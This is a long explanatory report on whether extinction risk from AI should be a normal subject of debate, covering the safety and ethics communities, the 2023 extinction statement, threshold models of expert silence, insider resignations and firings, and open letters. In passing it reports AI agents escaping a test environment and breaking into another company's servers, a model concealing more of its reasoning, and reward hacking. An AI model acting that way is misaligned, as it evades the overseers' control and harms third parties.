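# Whether distant AI risk should be a normal subject of debate among researchers and policymakers, and what that costs

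## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Researchers have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, but for most of that time few said publicly that their work might lead to human extinction. Many now say so, and they want scientists, ministers and company directors to discuss the possibility as openly as they discuss pandemics or nuclear war. Other researchers think this is a mistake. They argue that treating extinction as a respectable subject of debate draws attention away from the harm AI already does and benefits the companies that sell it.

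An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Most warnings of existential risk from AI concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. But Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, thought it conceivable that an AI system could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

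Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, disinformation, job loss and use in war. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites a taxonomy that also covers hateful output, users who come to rely too heavily on a model, and the energy that training consumes.

A subject is normalised when it was once considered disreputable but experts and officials can now raise it without losing standing. A normal subject can still be disputed. Economists, for example, can argue for or against a wealth tax and keep their reputations.

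### Three questions that people run together

People disagree about whether AI poses a real existential risk, whether experts and officials should discuss that risk openly, and whether it should come before present harms when governments and funders allocate money and time. This report is about the second question and covers the other two only where an argument about open discussion depends on them.

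In practice, people easily confuse whether the risk is real, whether it should take priority, and whether it should be debated publicly. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned in a passage quoted by Prospect that people who build regulation around a "future fantasy" give up on governing existing technology. The word "fantasy" implies that the risk isn't real, while the rest of the warning is about priority. Stilgoe could hold both views and still welcome a public debate about extinction, even if only because he wanted the idea to be defeated.

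A researcher can consistently think extinction likely and still prefer to keep quiet, for fear that talk of all-powerful machines will make governments want to build them first. Critch and Krueger deliberately separated the question of whether an AI catastrophe is likely from the question of whether researchers should discuss it. They wrote that they hoped to draw other researchers into the discussion, and that their main goal was neither to show that such a catastrophe was likely nor to make preventing it an overriding ethical priority.

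How much debate a person wants about distant AI risk rightly depends in part on how large they think the risk is, because if everyone knew it to be zero, there would be nothing to discuss. But estimates of the risk differ enormously, and open argument is one of the few ways to find out which to believe.

### Why "far-future" is a disputed label

Critics often call extinction a far-future or speculative concern, usually meaning that it depends on a long chain of unproved steps. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) called this "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals": today's language models would first have to lead to a machine that surpasses people in every domain, and that machine would then have to destroy humanity.

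Many of the people who warn about AI catastrophe think it could happen within about a decade. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low and expects the danger to come from superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, according to the full post in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* These claims don't prove that the dates are right, but they do show that "far-future" misdescribes the risk these people are warning about.

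The word "distant" used to fit AI risk better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years until 2023, when he shortened his estimate to 20 years or less.

The older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", have the same problem. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) pointed out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that bias and inequality are not short-term problems, since they will persist for the foreseeable future, while loss of control over AI could do serious harm within a decade. They also noted that "near-term" can sound like an insult, suggesting short-sightedness, and "long-term" like self-praise, suggesting wisdom. Below, "distant AI risk" means harm expected from AI systems more capable than today's, where "distant" refers to capability and implies no date.

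### From the margins to the mainstream

People worried about machines taking control long before AI existed. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold real supremacy over the world, and in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He didn't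 call for any action, and for decades hardly anyone else did.

People eventually organised around the idea largely outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000 and wrote at length about machines that improve themselves. Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum that Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes as still an important venue for debates on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to readers outside the forum. By 2015, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were voicing concern, and AI researchers had signed an open letter on making the technology robust and beneficial.

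Engineers could do little with a philosophical argument, but in 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five problems they could work on. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A researcher could study reward hacking in a video game without mentioning extinction.

In the preface of ARCHES, written in June 2020, Critch and Krueger said they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Both were well-read specialists, but they had not done a systematic search. The claim also depends on the words "explicitly" and "at length", since ARCHES itself reviews several earlier safety agendas, one of them with "superintelligence" in its title. Still, the remark suggests that six years after Bostrom's book, technical researchers who cared about existential risk mostly wrote about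 related problems instead.

The two authors offered four reasons. First, survival involves too many stakeholders for any single researcher to take on. Second, most work relevant to it also has a smaller application that is easier to explain. Third, computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do. Fourth, the public first met the idea in science fiction, which put some academics off. The last two reasons concern custom and reputation, not whether the risk is real. Krueger later told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe".

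Distant AI risk has quickly become a mainstream subject. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* dates the shift to 2022 and credits part of it to money from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange, FTX, soon went bankrupt. ChatGPT appeared late that year, and in 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years. By September 2026 the subject had reached national politics in the United States, where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon were at the same conference, according to The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026).

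### Two research communities

The people who built this field are now known as the AI safety community. Its early money came mostly from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. The largest was Open Philanthropy, founded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum study that logs the field's grants and institutions, puts the foundation's yearly spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $81.7 million at its peak in 2021. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article nonetheless criticises the field as a closed circle. By the forum study's count, governments have given more than philanthropists since about 2023.

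The AI ethics community grew instead out of research on biased algorithms, together with critical theory and the social study of science. Its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), both date from 2018. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched one of its best-known institutions, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), in December 2021, a year after her ouster from Google. In DAIR's announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster*, she objected that people had come to treat AI as superhuman and so to believe it was inevitable and beyond their control.

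Long-established foundations pay for much of this work. Ford and MacArthur helped to fund DAIR, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reports $26 million for a joint ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard between 2017 and 2022. In October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, though that sum also covers the arts, education and labour (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*).

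AI safety and AI ethics researchers both want to prevent harm from AI, and both distrust the companies' promises. They disagree about what has gone wrong when a system does harm. Suppose a hiring program rejects qualified women. A safety researcher will tend to think its designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher will tend to think it accurately copies an unfair labour market, which a better objective would not repair by itself. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarize the contrast as one between control and justice.

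These groups became rivals not because their methods differed but because they believed they were competing for the same attention. This was especially so after March 2023, when safety advocates' open letter calling for a pause in AI training was widely publicized and ethics researchers objected that it overlooked harms already under way. Bristow and colleagues collected complaints from both sides. Ethics researchers complained that a narrow and privileged group was assigning probabilities to catastrophe without evidence and had taken over the conversation with regulators. Safety researchers complained that their critics dismissed the danger with name-calling instead of arguments. Behind these complaints, they also found two real disagreements: how likely AI is to escape human control, and whether to weigh everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, or to put those who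 are worst off today first.

The dispute was also about standing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundaries of a discipline determine who counts as an expert and who gets invited to speak to governments. They want "AI safety" to cover every harm from AI, including both bias and catastrophe. Money also plays some part, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to explain the divide by financial interest and competition alone.

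The two groups publish largely apart. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author ties joined researchers of the same kind. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked with the vocabulary of both fields. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model grade 3,536 papers by how far each engaged with the other field. It placed 95.4% under "disengagement" and only 32 papers under open confrontation. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest mark for engagement whether its authors were hostile or just working on something else, so the result is better evidence that the fields rarely discuss each other than that they are hostile. The fiercest exchanges have taken place in open letters, in the press and on social media.

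### What each side says normalisation does

Those who want the debate to be normal claim these benefits:

- Researchers who worry in private can say so without damage to their careers, and can learn how many colleagues agree.
- Claims about extinction meet criticism from outsiders instead of circulating among people who already believe them.
- Governments gain time to prepare for a disaster that they could not reverse.

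Their opponents claim these costs:

- Attention and money go to hypothetical victims and leave less for the people whom AI harms today.
- AI companies profit, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and because they can help to write rules that burden smaller rivals.
- Superintelligence starts to look like a prize, and companies and governments race harder to reach it.
- Experts who present guesses as forecasts lose the public's trust, and with it their hearing when better evidence arrives.

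## Why experts kept quiet, and how public statements change that

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that experts, journalists and officials were already discussing many risks from AI, but that it could still be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. They wanted to open up that discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

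The organisers' main claim was that more of their colleagues were worried than would say so, and that a public list of names would lead more of them to speak up.

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk by the day of its release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote the standard textbooks, professors at Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign. The best-known of those who didn't was Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and shared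 the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the text was only 22 words long so that people who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy could still sign it. He thought a list of 30 proposed interventions would have diluted the message.

Some critics complained that such warnings distracted from AI's real-world problems. Hendrycks replied that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products while starting on the "potential catastrophes around the corner", as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. He compared the signatories to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. His reply shows that a society can attend to both problems, but not whether societies actually do.

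### Why worried researchers said nothing

David Krueger, who co-wrote the ARCHES agenda, helped push for the statement. He told O'Brien that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction. He said other scientists hesitated to speak partly because they didn't want to seem to claim that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". Krueger thought a system could threaten humanity without being self-aware or setting its own goals.

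Ridicule damages reputations, and it probably most affects people who speak early and have little standing. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, describe how this can lead a young researcher to avoid a topic they consider important, because they expect that the community doesn't value it and that reviewers will reject work on it.

When many people keep quiet for this reason, they can create pluralistic ignorance, in which many privately hold a view but each believes that few others do. Each researcher knows they are keeping quiet out of caution but assumes that others are quiet because they aren't concerned. Hendrycks thought this had happened in AI. He told Roose it was a "very common misconception, even in the A.I. community" that there were only a handful of "doomers", and said that many people would express concern in private.

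Two researchers who privately admit their worries over lunch correct the mistake only about each other. If someone then emailed every researcher separately to say that half the field was worried, each would know the figure but not whether the others had read it too, or whether they would support a colleague who spoke up. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A list of names on the front page of a newspaper comes close to creating common knowledge, because each reader can see that all the others have access to the same list.

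### Ten researchers and one gap

The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such silences end. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. If we know everyone's threshold, we can calculate how many people will eventually act.

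Suppose ten researchers are all worried about extinction. One will say so publicly even if nobody else has. A second will speak once one other person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and those two are enough for the third, until all ten have spoken.

If the second researcher were slightly more cautious and waited for two others to speak instead of one, the first would still speak, but nobody would follow her, because nobody would have a threshold of 1. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers would fall from ten to one. Anyone who judged opinion by public statements would conclude that only one researcher in the group was worried, when all ten are.

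Let F(n) be the number of researchers whose threshold is n or lower. Speech spreads while F(n) is greater than n and stops when the two are equal. In the original group, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, and so on up to F(9) = 10, so it stops only when all ten have spoken. In the altered group, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so it stops after one. The rest of the sequence is unchanged from F(2) = 3 onward, so if any second person spoke, for whatever reason, the other eight would follow.

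A joint statement can close this gap. The organiser asks each researcher privately whether they would sign if enough others did, and publishes all the names at once only after enough have agreed, so nobody has to go first. The organisers of the 2023 statement did something similar. Roose reports that they first showed it to a few eminent people, including Hinton, and that it then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. In Granovetter's simplest case every speaker counts equally, but a Turing Award winner's name surely reassures a junior engineer more than another junior engineer's does. The short text probably helped too, since it committed signatories to very little.

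Small differences in thresholds matter less in real groups than among the ten researchers. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to these differences. In the example, one cautious researcher speaking on impulse would be enough to get the rest to speak.

The economist Timur Kuran used a related idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. A trivial event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can therefore bring down a regime that seemed unshakeable. The comparison is limited, because researchers risk ridicule or a stalled career, which is much milder than what dissidents risk under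 a dictatorship. But it would explain how a subject could look fringe for years and then become respectable within months. In one small sign of the change, the newsletter post *AI 14 a very good sentence* reports that "no one laughed" this time when someone raised the question of extinction at the White House after the 2023 statement.

### How far private and public views differed

All of this assumes that researchers misjudged each other. Michael and colleagues tested that assumption directly in May and June 2022, a year before the statement. They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a claim and what share of their peers would agree. Pluralistic ignorance would appear as a gap between the actual and predicted shares.

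The survey team found large gaps between some predictions and the actual answers. Respondents predicted that 47% of their peers would agree that simply scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. There was no such gap on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Respondents predicted a near-even split on whether NLP researchers should make understanding its benefits and risks a significant priority, and 58% agreed that they should. The team called AGI a "known controversy".

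That counts against Hendrycks's diagnosis, though not decisively. The 327 respondents were only about 5% of those eligible, and research priorities are a much less sensitive subject than extinction. Respondents with no idea what their colleagues thought might also have guessed about half, which happened to be right on this question. Another result points the opposite way from his diagnosis. Respondents underestimated by more than 15 percentage points the share of their peers who thought NLP research had been good for the world, and Michael and colleagues suggested that pessimists might be over-represented in public discussion.

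Hinton told the press that he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. His departure suggests that a senior scientist felt constrained by his employer. It is weaker evidence that he had hidden his fears for years, because he had only recently changed his mind about how soon general-purpose AI would arrive.

Jacob Coxon made the most direct claim that experts sound calmer in public than in private when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in his resignation thread that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that the same people expressed fear to him in private, according to Hindustan Times. He denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but believed they had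 to get to superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that agreements between American companies to slow down had become more feasible, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He ended by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) interprets Coxon's complaint to be that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work.

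Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what staff believed. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, making it reliably act as people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there on overseeing AI systems, also agreed, writing in a personal capacity. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he wrote in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Marks added that many staff at AI companies desperately wanted to slow down. He attributed their failure to do so to commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would overtake them.

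Within three days, the news site Zeteo had collected similar warnings from nine current and former AI company staff, including Coxon, and asked why they had taken so long. One of them, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, said posting might "get me into (more) trouble".

After one person spoke, others quickly followed, as the threshold model predicts. But Coxon was far from the first. Hundreds of company staff had already signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition to slow AI development, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement using the word "extinction" three years earlier. Coxon said in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he was no whistleblower and had only said in public what researchers say in private. The posts suggest that by 2026 insiders were mostly holding back how strong and urgent their fear was, since its existence was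 already public. Coxon named no executives, so his claim about them rests on his word alone.

### What speaking costs inside a company

University researchers who spoke up mainly risked ridicule. Company staff can also lose money or their jobs. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

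Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, because staff must stay six months before their shares vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to talk up Anthropic's value. However, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he still holds shares in OpenAI.

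The most serious dispute about the consequences of speaking out began around the end of September 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact there. Meanwhile, all three were urging the industry to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow an AI model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes down.

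On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A week later the company called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and the three deny ever sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

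OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a public note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the researchers described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The leaders did not say what the breach was.

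The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the firing. Korbak says the company told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem. Korbak and Balesni believe the real reason was their safety work.

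Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right while the company withholds its evidence. It may have good legal reasons for doing so, as Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, though he is inclined to distrust the company because of its record. In April 2024 it had fired two researchers over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the leak allegation was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

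OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public alarm before the firings. Mowshowitz reprints a post in which Balesni, then still an employee, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and another in which Korbak said how happy he was to be allowed to criticise the company openly. So even on the researchers' own account, they got into trouble mostly for what they did with outsiders and inside the company. There is little sign that saying "extinction" in public was enough to end a career there.

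The firings may still keep others quiet. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling the company's open culture (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. In Granovetter's terms, an unexplained dismissal raises everyone's threshold, because people who don't know what is allowed will be more cautious than the rules require. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. This silence could do more harm than the older kind. Outsiders already know that some OpenAI staff fear extinction, but to judge that fear they need evidence about how the models behave, and much of it is available only inside the company.

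### Other reasons for silence, and for signing

The case for joint statements rests on the assumption that fear kept experts quiet, but some had doubts or had never thought much about the matter. A computer scientist who works on medical imaging, for example, may have little to say about extinction because it is outside their field. Outsiders can't tell this silence from silence caused by fear. The 2023 list doesn't help, because it shows who signed but not how many people the organisers asked or how many refused. Anonymous surveys are better for telling the two apart, since they reach people who would never sign a public letter, but they don't show a nervous researcher which colleagues are willing to speak publicly.

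Signatures can also spread without anyone learning anything new about AI. *Threshold models of social influence* describes how people join a cause partly because they infer its likely success from who else has joined. Suppose that Hinton and Bengio sign after years of thought, and that 300 others sign because they did. The list then has 302 names and perhaps two independent judgments. Once enough others have signed to meet a person's threshold, that person may need very little conviction of their own to sign. Macy and Evtushenko examined the extreme case, in which collective action succeeds even though the group has only a weak interest in the outcome.

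The wording of the 2023 statement adds to the difficulty, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as honestly as one who puts it at 50%. The statement made it common knowledge that hundreds of prominent people thought the risk worth serious effort, but it could not do the same for how large they thought the risk was, because they had never agreed on that.

Public statements can also put pressure on sceptics. When the statement came out, the technology site 9to5Mac remarked that it offered safety in numbers, and that it would now take "an even braver person" to dismiss fears that so many luminaries shared. If so, some sceptics might start to hide their doubts, as believers once hid their worries. Prominent sceptics show little sign of this. LeCun declined to sign, and after Coxon's thread Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions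 of armageddon irresponsible. But a doctoral student might have reason to fear colleagues' disapproval, which was never much of a threat to famous men with large companies behind them.

Finally, insiders are an unusual group. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work for the companies building it, where they spend their days with others who think the same. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and moved in rationalist circles in London. Three of the six members of his International Mathematical Olympiad team went on to work for AI companies, as Hindustan Times reports, and people at safety non-profits quickly amplified his thread. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes the insiders as a "niche community" that puts probabilities on things nobody knows how to estimate. Marcus, a longstanding critic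 of AI hype, adds that most of them know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. He thinks Coxon exaggerates how soon it could happen, but found Coxon's account of the companies disconcerting and plausible.

Selection doesn't explain everything about Coxon. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, and had never belonged to a safety team. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and when a friend urged him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous, he stayed. Marks's remark about seniority is harder to interpret. Senior staff may worry more because they have seen more, or Anthropic's most senior people may have been worried before they arrived, since its founders left OpenAI and built a company that stressed safety from the start.

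## How experts have tried to reach agreement through letters, meetings and panels

Readers can learn from a list of names that many people share a worry, but they learn little about what those people would agree to do. Researchers have tried to work that out in closed meetings, in open letters with more specific demands, and on panels that write reports for governments. The value of their agreement depends heavily on who took part and what happened to those who disagreed.

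### Closed meetings

The first organised attempt by mainstream AI researchers to agree on distant AI risk ended with a reassuring conclusion. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who in 2008 was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists its 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. After months of emails and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

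The co-chairs' interim findings, published that August as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup advised scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention back to shorter-term challenges. The co-chairs gave no probability and did not say how many members disagreed. They mentioned only that some panelists wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better in order to judge its likelihood.

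The panel was more worried about other dangers. Its members could imagine malicious software that would learn about its victims over long periods and then act in secret. They knew of no such attacks, but advised researchers to work on defences before criminals tried one.

About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the participants as too alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he thought, because machines were finally starting to see and hear. In 2009 the co-chairs had noted that AI scientists openly called their field's pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a fair reason to expect no catastrophe soon, but it could not justify the panel's advice to reassure people about the long term.

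Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had already paused some experiments, and at the meeting they agreed to match safety precautions to the danger of each experiment and to rule out some experiments altogether. The 1975 organisers made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda.

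Selman doubted that AI researchers could repeat this success. The biologists knew which experiments were dangerous and could contain them physically. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because self-driving cars need it too.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and outsiders who had been warning about superintelligence, such as Nick Bostrom. It kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. Two years later the institute held another conference, at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles for AI. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of participants supported it. Several thousand AI researchers then signed the list, according to *Activism by the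 AI Community* (Belfield, 2020).

One of the principles was that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities, since there was no consensus on them. The participants agreed on this principle unanimously, or nearly so, despite their different views about those limits. Another principle was that catastrophic or existential risks deserve planning in proportion to their expected impact. People could endorse this however large or small they thought the risk was, as they could with the later statement on extinction.

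Within eight years, one group of experts at Asilomar had advised reassuring the public and another had endorsed planning for existential risk. Selman's slides suggest that some of this difference reflected a real change of opinion, but the second group also included people who had not been invited to the first.

### Open letters

Participants in a meeting can argue over a sentence until most of them accept it. An open letter doesn't allow this, because the people who receive it can only sign it, ignore it or write another one.

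The Puerto Rico meeting led to an open letter recommending more research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. Belfield reports that more than 8,000 people signed it. The letter mentioned avoiding "pitfalls" but not extinction, although an attached research agenda discussed how to control superintelligent machines. Few AI researchers oppose making AI do what people want, so a signature was very little evidence of what the signer thought about catastrophe.

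In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Because anyone could add a name online, pranksters added false ones, including Yann LeCun's. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had just founded his own AI company, but none of the leading companies paused.

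The pause letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. But they thought fearmongering about powerful digital minds overshadowed these proposals and gave AI companies free publicity. They argued that the harm came from what people and companies were already doing with automated systems, and that regulators should require transparency and stop the exploitation of workers.

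The four thought the letter's framing was wrong, so they could not have fixed it by changing a clause or two. They also feared that readers would count their paper as support for the letter.

The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, was shorter and went further. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The first signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and more than 100,000 people have since signed. The signatories did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

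In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in case the world later wanted to use them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. When the count was recorded, 1,171 employees had signed.

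| Letter | What signatories asked for | Who could sign | Signatures | Leaders of major AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Anyone | More than 8,000 | DeepMind's founders signed |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Anyone | More than 30,000 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
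| October 2025 | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Anyone | More than 100,000 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
| July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow AI research | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,171 | Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed |

The boldest demand drew the most signatures, but the totals aren't comparable because the 2025 organisers ran a public campaign, while the 2026 organisers accepted only company employees. Vague wording affects who signs more than how many sign. The heads of the three leading companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but none of them had signed the call for a pause two months earlier.

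Organisers can attract more signatures by making a letter's request broader, but the letter then shows less about support for any specific policy. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 out of 1,000 researchers want to halt the most advanced AI work. A letter calling for more safety research might attract all 200 of them and 600 of the others, so only a quarter of its 800 signers would want a halt. A letter calling for the halt itself might attract 100 of the 200, because the rest fear for their careers, and 40 other researchers who sign out of loyalty to friends. It would have just 140 signers, but 71% of them would want a halt. The longer list would look more impressive to a minister, but it would give almost no evidence of whether researchers want a halt.

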